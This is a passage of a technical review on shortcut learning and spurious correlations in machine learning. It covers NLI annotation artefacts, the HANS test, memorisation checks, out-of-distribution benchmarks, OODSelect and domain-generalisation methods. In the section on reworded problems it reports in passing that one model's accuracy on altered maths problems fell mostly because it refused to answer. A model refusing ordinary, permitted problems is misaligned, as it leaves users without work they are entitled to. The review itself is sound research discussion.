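To build these datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. Because the workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, their writing habits became correlated with the labels. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis replaces the woman and the two men with "at least three people", the uncertain one adds a motive (providing for her family), and the false one contains "not". Researchers call these patterns annotation artefacts.

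Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspect that some of the annotators' habits came from their instructions. In the SNLI guidelines' example, dogs in a field became "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of a true hypothesis. Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words or punctuation marks) belong to the uncertain class.

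They then trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it couldn't tell what followed from what, yet it labeled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI correctly. Always choosing the most common label would give about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that a hypothesis-only model significantly beat that strategy on six of ten NLI datasets.

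Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair easy if their classifier labeled it correctly and hard if it didn't. The best full model they tested, which saw both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. A model that used only the classifier's clues would have scored 0% on the hard pairs, so the full model must also have compared the sentences to some extent.

Deleting the easy pairs from the training set doesn't solve the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the remaining examples with "no" belong to the other two classes, and the word becomes a clue for those. Having language models write the sentences doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis also do well on datasets written by language models, and that a classifier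 trained on one model's sentences does better on another model's sentences than on SNLI.

### The HANS test

Word overlap is a clue that involves both sentences. Workers could quickly produce a true hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of the true hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS test set to find out whether models rely on word overlap (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019).

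A model that judges entailment by word overlap will answer that the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", because every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. That answer is wrong, since the actor did the paying. The same shortcut gives the right answer for the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". BERT, trained on MultiNLI, got essentially all passive pairs right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, and none when it didn't.

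HANS has 30,000 pairs that test three related heuristics. Each heuristic gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50.

| Heuristic: the hypothesis follows if it is... | Pair that it gets wrong | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
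| An unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, so the failure didn't show in its ordinary test score. Difficulty alone would push accuracy towards 50%, so it can't explain accuracy near zero. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, but they were about equally accurate whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise.

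The training data did little to discourage the overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise only, so a model can handle those with a separate shortcut about negation. When the researchers added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%.

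Part of that gain came from new shortcuts. In one run they left out the passive pairs in which the hypothesis follows but kept those in which it doesn't. BERT then got all the left-out pairs wrong, probably because it had learned that a hypothesis doesn't follow from a passive premise.

### What pretraining and size changed

Pretraining helped a little. BERT scored 16% on sentence pairs where the overlap heuristic fails, while the three other models that McCoy and colleagues tested, which had trained only on MultiNLI, scored 1 or 2%. *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the test with BERT and got 9.5% on such pairs. Combining a method for finding shortcuts with training that discounts them raised this to 54.3%, with an uncertainty of about 19 points.

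Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested current models by deleting all the nouns from NLI pairs, which leaves many of the pairs impossible for people to judge, and measuring how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. With three classes, a model that falls from 90% to 60% keeps (60 − 33.3)/(90 − 33.3), or 47%. They compared MultiNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that strong models would get wrong, which leaves fewer clues. One of the models, RoBERTa, is similar to BERT and had been trained on NLI data. The others are general language models without such special training.

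| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | MultiNLI, kept without nouns | ANLI accuracy | ANLI, kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The two OLMo models trained on the same data, so comparing them best isolates the effect of size. The larger one was 10 points more accurate on ANLI but kept about the same share as the smaller one on MultiNLI without nouns. Only Grok 4.7 kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI, and it was the only model that reasoned before answering. That result comes from one model and 400 pairs per dataset.

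These figures show that much of MultiNLI can be solved without the nouns, but not that a model relies on the remaining words when it can read the whole sentence. ANLI is also harder than MultiNLI, which might contribute to its larger losses.

Other evidence on overlap is correlational. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tended to do worse on metaphor datasets with longer sentences and less overlap between premise and hypothesis, but longer sentences may be harder regardless of overlap.

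### Clues or memorised test items

MultiNLI has been on the web for years, so a language model's pretraining data may include its test pairs. This overlap, called contamination, is another possible explanation for correct answers on damaged pairs, since the model might match a damaged pair to the original and reproduce a memorised label.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could check this directly for OLMo because its developers publish its training data. They searched an earlier version of that data for 13-word sequences from each test pair. They found premises from 21% of the MultiNLI pairs and from over 70% of the pairs in the first two rounds of ANLI, which use Wikipedia passages. Hypotheses appeared in only 1 to 4% of cases. Models didn't keep more accuracy on pairs whose premises were in the data, but the search would miss paraphrased copies.

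Indirect tests of memorization can overstate how much a model remembers. The researchers hid a word in each pair and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. On the sentence-pair tasks, it succeeded in 43 to 70% of cases, but the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence, so the model could have copied it. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the pair, the rate fell to between 23 and 35%.

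Better evidence comes from new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that weren't being tested wrote the hypotheses, 168 in MultiNLI's style and 148 without its best-known clues, and volunteers checked the labels. With the nouns removed from the pairs, all eight models kept more accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). Memorisation can't explain this difference, because none of the models had seen the pairs.

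With so few pairs, the difference for any one model has a standard error of roughly 8 points, and four of the eight differences are below 10. A second comparison is more convincing. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words such as "not", the order reversed for all seven models tested, by 12 to 26 points, as we would expect if the advantage came from those small words. But the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses, and most labels had only one checker.

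With no words removed, every model scored at least 93% on the pairs without clues. Current language models can therefore draw these inferences without the clues, but a high score on MultiNLI doesn't show whether a model did so. Models with undisclosed training data may also have memorised MultiNLI. GPT-4o and the other hosted models relied on the clues in the new pairs but showed little sign of doing so on MultiNLI, and nobody has explained why.

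Models may also answer from prior knowledge. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance when the evidence passages were removed. The questions contain no obvious clues to the answers, so the models probably relied on biology they had already learned.

### Sentence structure and subject matter

A model can also learn to associate a grammatical pattern with a subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each subject its own sequence of parts of speech. A fact about a country might read "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". A fact about a genre would use a different but equally vague structure, so that the wording didn't reveal the subject.

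They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 such sentences and asked the models to complete the facts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the antonym test, they kept each sentence's structure but replaced key words with their opposites, so the sentence no longer stated the fact.

| Model | Usual structure | Another subject's structure | Usual structure, antonyms | Paraphrase in a new structure |
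|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93 | 42 | 90 | 53 |
| 7B | 92 | 51 | 90 | 75 |
| 13B | 94 | 40 | 93 | 84 |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when a fact appeared in another subject's structure. Paraphrasing lowered the smallest model's accuracy nearly as much, so its problem may have been unfamiliar phrasing in general. The largest model stayed fairly accurate on paraphrases but not when the structure belonged to another subject, which is better evidence for a learned link between subject and structure.

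The evidence is much weaker for such links in models that Shaib and colleagues didn't train themselves. In a test of sentiment classification on short texts, they replaced some words in the prompts with synonyms and compared prompts from a model's "own" domain with prompts from other domains. With prompts from other domains, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36% and OLMo-2-7B's from 85% to 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 33%.

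But Shaib and colleagues counted a prompt as in-domain if the model answered its original wording correctly, and as cross-domain if it didn't. A model that found some prompts harder for any reason would therefore show a gap. The scores may also come from very few cases, because they look like fractions with small denominators (Llama's four in-domain scores are all multiples of one sixth). Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they don't know whether those models were trained on the data in question. They didn't test any reasoning models.

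They also found that the grammatical form of a request could affect whether a model refused it. Safety training may therefore teach models to refuse requests based partly on their form, not only on their content.

### Testing on another dataset

Researchers often look for shortcuts by testing a model on a second dataset for the same task. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examines this method for question answering, where a model must find the answer in a passage. One known shortcut is to pick a phrase that appears near words from the question.

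They measured how much less accurate popular models trained on the SQuAD dataset were on questions that a given shortcut couldn't solve. They ranked the models by this drop, averaged over five shortcuts, and compared the ranking with those from other datasets. The table gives the rank correlations, and its last column shows how much a model trained on each dataset relied on the shortcuts, as a percentage drop in accuracy.

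| Dataset | Correlation with the shortcut ranking | Drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 (the study gives both) | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD, held-out questions | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were much less reliable for ranking models than ordinary held-out questions from SQuAD. A rank correlation of 0.09 means that a ranking puts two models in the right order only about 55% of the time. The top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could have a 23% larger average dependence on shortcuts.

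One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts, much as X-rays from different hospitals share chest drains. This is only part of the explanation, since models trained on TriviaQA relied heavily on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was still the best test for them. The comparison may also make SQuAD look better than it should, because Štefánik and colleagues measured the shortcuts on SQuAD's own held-out questions. Even so, researchers should check that a suspected shortcut fails on the second dataset before using that dataset as a test.

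### Reworded and padded problems

Researchers often test current models by rewording mathematics problems or adding irrelevant details. If accuracy falls, the model may have relied on the original phrasing or memorised the published problem. The new version may also just be harder to read.

Paraphrasing alone now has a fairly small effect on accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 94.0% to 89.7% and GPT-4o's from 94.0% to 89.2%. On another set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

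Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on equivalent restatements of theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 86% of the time but answered consistently on only half of the theorems, while DeepSeek V3 was right 96.4% of the time and consistent on 82%. If hard theorems caused all the errors, a model would get every version of them wrong and be perfectly consistent. The inconsistency must therefore come from the wording or from chance.

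The difference in accuracy could account for most of the large gap in consistency. If each theorem had five versions and errors fell on them at random, a model with 86% accuracy would get all five right 47% of the time, and one with 96.4% accuracy would do so 83% of the time. These rates are close to the reported figures.

Padding a problem requires more care, because the extra clause must not change the answer. For *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three irrelevant but natural-sounding clauses per problem template, and the researchers picked one by hand. Having the model write code to solve a problem offers little protection, since the program will be wrong if the model misreads the problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that code-based prompting was the least robust method when names and numbers changed.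 It also cites earlier work in which code-based prompting was especially vulnerable to unnecessary information.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger reasoning models on competition problems altered in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about 50% for two smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer.

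Most of these alterations scramble the text, for example by reversing words or writing the problem in a zigzag, and the model receives instructions for undoing them. Failures may therefore reflect trouble with decoding. All the models handled the changes closest to rewording, such as inserting "not not", relatively well. The best models' small drops in performance don't prove sound reasoning either, because the original problems are public and a model that decodes one might recognise it.

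None of these studies covers the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and no published rewording test of them has been found.

### What "in-distribution" can mean for a web-trained model

Counting the backgrounds in Waterbirds shows how the test set differs from the training set. For a language model trained on much of the public web, and usually on undisclosed data, it is unclear what to count, because the model may have seen the test item itself, the passage it was based on, or only similar text.

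Checking whether a test's words appear in the training data is not enough to tell whether the test is in-distribution. Nearly every test looks in-distribution by this measure, including those that models fail. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that two web collections each contained 99.99% of the vocabulary of ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. Yet models of the same size, trained on equal amounts of text from one collection or the other, scored 73.7% and 70.2%.

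Testing a model only on text newer than its training data isn't enough either. Such a test can rule out memorisation, but a model can still score well on it by using a spurious feature. The new NLI pairs in MultiNLI's style came from text that no model had seen, but they contained the same link between "not" and contradiction as the old ones, so the shortcut still worked.

Testing whether a particular correlation still holds is more useful here than asking whether a whole dataset is out-of-distribution. HANS tests a correlation by keeping the same words and changing who did what to whom. Researchers can run such a test without access to the training data, but they must first guess which feature the model relies on.

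## How much of the loss spurious correlations explain

Tests such as HANS can show that a model relies on a particular spurious feature, but they do not measure how much of the accuracy lost in ordinary use is due to such features. The main reason to suspect that the share is small comes from comparisons of many models.

### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues, in their study of ImageNet models, and Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the line*, found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher accuracy under natural shift too, even when all the models do worse on the new data. On a graph of out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, the models lie close to a rising line.

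The line is nearly straight only after a transformation. The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, use a definition from Miller and colleagues. For some constant a and a small ε, every model f satisfies

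$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The line rises if a is positive and falls if it is negative. The quantity measured in practice is the correlation r between the transformed accuracies.

If models rely heavily on spurious features, out-of-distribution accuracy should fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. In the earlier cow-or-camel example, a model that used only shape would be right 80% of the time in both settings. The model that always follows the background is 15 points more accurate in-distribution (95%) but 30 points less accurate out-of-distribution (50%).

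Researchers have rarely seen such a reversal across many models, and some have concluded that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. But models can also differ in how well they recognise shapes. Suppose a model classifies a random share of photographs by background and the rest by shape. The table shows the resulting accuracies in per cent.

| Share decided by background | Accuracy when using shape | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Loss in points |
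|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| 50 | 80 | 87.5 | 65.0 | 22.5 |
| 100 | – | 95.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 30 | 70 | 77.5 | 64.0 | 13.5 |
| 30 | 80 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 13.5 |
| 30 | 90 | 91.5 | 78.0 | 13.5 |

The first three models differ only in how much they use the background, and they form a falling line. The last three use the background equally but differ in how well they recognise shapes. They form a rising line, even though the background causes the entire 13.5-point loss in each of these three models.

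A rising line is therefore evidence of how models differ from each other, but it doesn't explain why they all lose accuracy. It does suggest that choosing the model with the best in-distribution accuracy is usually sensible.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also cites Mania and Sra's explanation that many benchmarks contain only mild shifts. In these benchmarks, the same kinds of example are about as likely in both distributions, and a weaker model seldom gets right an example that a stronger one gets wrong.

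### Falling lines that model selection hides

Teney and colleagues argue that falling lines do occur in real data, but that researchers miss them because of how they choose models. Their main experiment used Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals.

They started with ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ERM models. They also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty that discouraged the layers in a set from responding to the same features. This gave another 24,000 models, with a much wider range of accuracies.

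Among models built on the same network, more passes usually raised in-distribution accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern was clearer among the more varied models, where both accuracies also improved together up to a point, beyond which further in-distribution gains came with losses at the new hospital.

Ordinary research practice can hide this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ERM models trained for ten passes, the falling lines disappeared. These models had almost the same in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracies at the new hospital. Using in-distribution accuracy to decide when to stop training has a similar effect, because it discards models that do worse on familiar data but better elsewhere.

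They also found falling lines in four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, where they measured worst-group accuracy. That result is unsurprising because Waterbirds contains a spurious correlation by design. Another was a set of research abstracts that models had to sort into 172 subject categories, with older and newer papers in separate splits. This shift is natural, but some categories probably became more common over time. Label shift could then produce the trade-off, since a model that matches the old frequencies better will match the new ones worse.

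The Camelyon17 result shows that a trend can rise across finished models even when it falls during the training of each one. It doesn't show how common this is, and few developers would use the method that produced the 24,000 additional models.

### Noisy labels and fitted training data

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, created falling lines to find out what causes them. They used coloured MNIST digits, with colour as the spurious feature, and replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. They trained small networks until they fitted every training example, then tested them on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. The line rose when few training labels were wrong and fell when many were.

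They repeated this with satellite images of 30 kinds of object, after introducing a correlation between the kind of object and the part of the world. They trained more than 400 models of different designs and widths, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. The line fell for models that had fitted all the noisy labels. It rose for models trained on clean labels and, less clearly, for models that hadn't fitted all the noisy ones. They report that the spurious correlation was also necessary for the line to fall.

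Their explanation is that memorising wrong labels makes a model give small weights to many irrelevant features. Suppose a linear classifier gives k such features a weight of w each. A shift moves every one of them against the classifier by γ on average, with independent variation of standard deviation σ. If C is the largest margin on a correctly classified example and kwγ is at least C, the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues simplifies to

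$$P(\text{error after shift}) \ge 1-\exp\left(-\frac{(kw\gamma-C)^2}{2kw^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With w = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, the average effect of 20 irrelevant features just cancels the largest margin. With 40 features, at least 71% of shifted examples fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and with 100, at least 99.97% do. In-distribution accuracy need not fall much. In simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because it also added wrong labels to memorise.

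Label noise with a probability of 0.5 is extreme, so these results show when the line can fall, not which way it usually goes. They also show that a spurious correlation alone does not always make it fall, since the line still rose for models trained on clean satellite labels, which could use the same correlation.

### How OODSelect searches for failures

Salaudeen and colleagues searched existing test sets for examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to do worse. Their method, OODSelect, starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each out-of-distribution example. An entry is 1 if the model classified the example correctly and 0 otherwise. The method then searches for the S examples on which the models' accuracy correlates most negatively with their in-distribution accuracy.

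Checking every subset is impossible, since there are about 17 trillion ways to pick just 10 examples from 100. OODSelect therefore gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. This search may not find the best subset, so an even more negative correlation could exist.

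The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models to find subsets, 20% to choose the search settings and 20% to measure the final correlation. The table shows the largest subset with a negative correlation, which they define as r of at most −0.3. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models. PACS and VLCS contain images of everyday objects, and Terra Incognita is a version of the camera-trap data.

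| Out-of-distribution data | Examples | r, all examples | Size of subset | r, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, other groups | 52,823 | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, new source | 2,656 | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
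| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, new camera | 6,122 | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-ray result is the most striking. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* says that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at a second. That is a strong claim to base on a correlation of −0.46, and the training images came from four collections rather than a single hospital. The pattern is much clearer in smaller subsets, with a correlation of −0.91 for 45,000 images (63% of the total) and −0.99 for 30,000 (42%).

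Models with better in-distribution accuracy can do worse on most new patients and still do better overall. Suppose such a model does 1 point worse on 77% of the new patients and 10 points better on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then about 1.5 points higher. Correlations don't depend on the size of these changes, so a correlation of −0.46 could go with a loss of 1 point or 20. OODSelect can therefore identify patients for whom better models do worse, but its correlations don't measure the size of the drop in accuracy.

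### Whether the search creates its own result

Choosing examples based on how models performed on them can reverse the models' ranking. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 images right and another gets 70. Only the better model is right on 20 images, and only the weaker one is right on 10. Removing the 20 images that only the better model got right puts the weaker model ahead by 70 to 60 on the remaining 80.

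The reversal also appeared in models that played no part in the search, which largely rules out the possibility that the two models used in the search had merely made different random mistakes. It persisted, with a weaker correlation, when the search and the test used different families of network. Random subsets of the X-rays kept a strongly positive correlation once they contained a few hundred images. Selecting the images farthest from the training data, as measured by CLIP's features, didn't produce the same negative correlations either.

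Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers don't drive their findings, but the results for PACS and hospital 5 of Camelyon17 cast some doubt on this. The rank correlation is positive in both subsets, so models with higher in-distribution accuracy still tended to rank higher out of distribution. A minority of models with extreme accuracies probably made r negative.

Another control used the examples that models misclassified most often. In small subsets of these, correlations were usually close to zero, so the team infers that OODSelect doesn't just find difficult or mislabelled examples. This inference is reasonable for examples that almost every model gets wrong. It is less convincing for mislabelled examples that strong models get "wrong" and weak models get "right" by mistake, because these would produce a negative correlation. Such examples could account for much of a small subset,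 though hardly for 77% of the X-rays.

The study tested its findings on held-out models but not on held-out X-rays. It therefore shows that better models consistently have trouble with certain X-rays, but not that doctors could tell in advance which new patients fall into that group. Researchers could test whether doctors can do so by describing the subset using half the images and checking the description on the other half. They could also run the search on new images from the training hospitals. If they found equally large subsets there, the change of hospital could not be the explanation.

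Even a stable falling line doesn't show that a spurious feature is the cause. Suppose the networks with the best in-distribution accuracy are also more likely to report an abnormality. They would do worse on borderline healthy patients, so a subset containing these patients and obviously ill ones would also produce a falling line. The proportion of healthy patients was almost the same in the selected X-rays (39%) as in the full set (38%), but this explanation is still possible because the obviously ill patients would keep the proportion steady. Different labelling rules at the new hospital could also produce a falling line.

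There are some clues about what the selected patients have in common. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected images, compared with 61% of the full set. The share of images with support devices also differed. These devices are a plausible shortcut, like the chest drains in images of collapsed lungs, but to confirm this, researchers would have to remove them from the images and see whether the predictions changed. For the photographs, the team asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the others, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

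### Misspecified benchmarks

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question whether the usual benchmarks can reveal reliance on spurious features. They call a benchmark misspecified if its distribution shift doesn't make the spurious features harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

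*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, states one such condition in words. The non-causal correlation must reverse out of distribution, or its signal must become weak enough compared with the noise.

The cow-or-camel models show what "sufficiently" means. The shape model is right in 80% of photographs in any dataset, and the background model is right whenever the background matches the animal. If the background matches in 95% of training photographs but only 85% of test photographs, the background model loses 10 points of accuracy but still beats the shape model. A benchmark with this shift would reward reliance on the background. The shape model wins only when the match rate falls below 80%. At 75%, for example, it wins even though the background still usually indicates the right animal. The threshold depends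 on how accurate a model can be without the spurious feature.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading test sets they examined still have accuracy on the line. They suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation abruptly. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) summarises their advice, which includes not averaging results across datasets or selecting models by tests that differ from the intended use.

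This is good advice for testing a remedy, because a remedy for spurious correlations can't help where those correlations do no harm. It is less useful for estimating how often they do harm. If researchers set aside every benchmark with a rising line, the remaining ones will make spurious correlations look more important than they are in a typical change of hospital or camera. Most existing benchmarks have rising lines, which may be evidence that such reversals are uncommon, at least among the shifts that researchers have collected.

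A benchmark also isn't suitable just because its line doesn't rise. Teney and colleagues describe datasets in which the line is flat because no model does well after a severe shift, which doesn't show that a spurious feature caused the poor performance.

### Invariant risk minimisation and DomainBed

If spurious correlations cause much of the loss, training methods that remove them should recover it. Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed one in 2019, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It requires training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and a record of where each example came from. IRM looks for features φ(x) for which the same final classifier w is the best possible in every environment e:

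$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\,\cdot\,\circ\varphi)\text{ for every } e$$

Suppose shape correctly identifies the animal in 80% of photographs at each of two farms, but the background matches the animal in 95% at one farm and 70% at the other. A matching background gives odds of 19 to 1 at the first farm and 7 to 3 at the second, so no single way of using it is best at both. Shape gives odds of 4 to 1 at both, so a classifier that uses only shape satisfies the condition. But if the background matched in 95% of photographs at both farms, a classifier that used it would also satisfy the condition, and would have a lower loss than one that used only shape.

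The choice of environments can matter for other methods too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results on coloured MNIST digits, where a positive percentage means that colour goes with the label and a negative one means that the relationship is reversed. Baseline methods did well in the +90% and +80% environments and poorly in the −90% environment. Adding a +70% environment still left the worst environment far behind the others, but the gap was much smaller when a −80% environment was added instead.

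*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods under the same conditions in the DomainBed test suite. The suite contains seven datasets, each with images from several sources or styles, and three ways of choosing the final model. When carefully implemented, ERM matched or beat the published state of the art across all the datasets.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) interprets DomainBed as showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation rather than better methods, and notes that performance gaps remained large in WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, find no clear evidence that specialised methods beat ERM across standard benchmarks.

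If developers choose the final model using only images from the training environments, they will tend to pick one that exploits the correlations those environments share. If they use test images instead, the comparison no longer reflects real use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete without a rule for choosing the model.

Pretraining is another complication. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's protocol doesn't address what a network may have learned about the test environment in pretraining. For instance, sketches aren't a new style for a network that has already seen many of them.

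### Benchmarks that disagree

Researchers do not agree on the best remedy even when they know the spurious feature. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 methods by worst-group accuracy. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied contexts, were negatively correlated. In the published results the paper started from, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

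They propose that a useful benchmark should meet three requirements. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they compare a model trained by ERM with one trained on a reweighted loss:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{correct labels of worst group}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels of worst group}\mid\text{ERM model})}$$

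K is positive if reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group more probable. The table gives some of the results. The spread is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, in percentage points, and the last column is the best method's worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Best method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | Last-layer retraining | 87.8 |
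| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.5 | Class-balanced loss | 75.1 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | Selective mixing of examples | 87.0 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 1.00 | 19.4 | Group DRO | 72.5 |
| ImageNetBG, unedited photographs | −0.01 | 0.7 | Classifier retraining, balanced classes | 78.2 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | Group DRO | 75.6 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | Focal loss, which emphasises hard examples | 37.8 |

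Six different methods each come first on at least one of these seven benchmarks. ERM does about equally well on all groups of ImageNetBG, so a method designed to help the worst group can improve little there. On NICO++, performance differs considerably between groups but reweighting doesn't help, which suggests that something other than the spurious feature makes some groups hard. Bell and colleagues advise developers to find the benchmark whose K is closest to that of their own data and use a method that does well on it.

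K is an imperfect measure of the role of spurious correlations because it depends on whether reweighting works, and reweighting may not work for large networks. MultiNLI's K is slightly negative, although its annotation artefacts are among the best documented in the field and group DRO is the best method on it. Bell and colleagues report almost identical values when they calculate K with group DRO, so this weakness may not affect most of their results. A low K is still weaker evidence than a direct test of which features the model uses.

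### What a failed remedy shows

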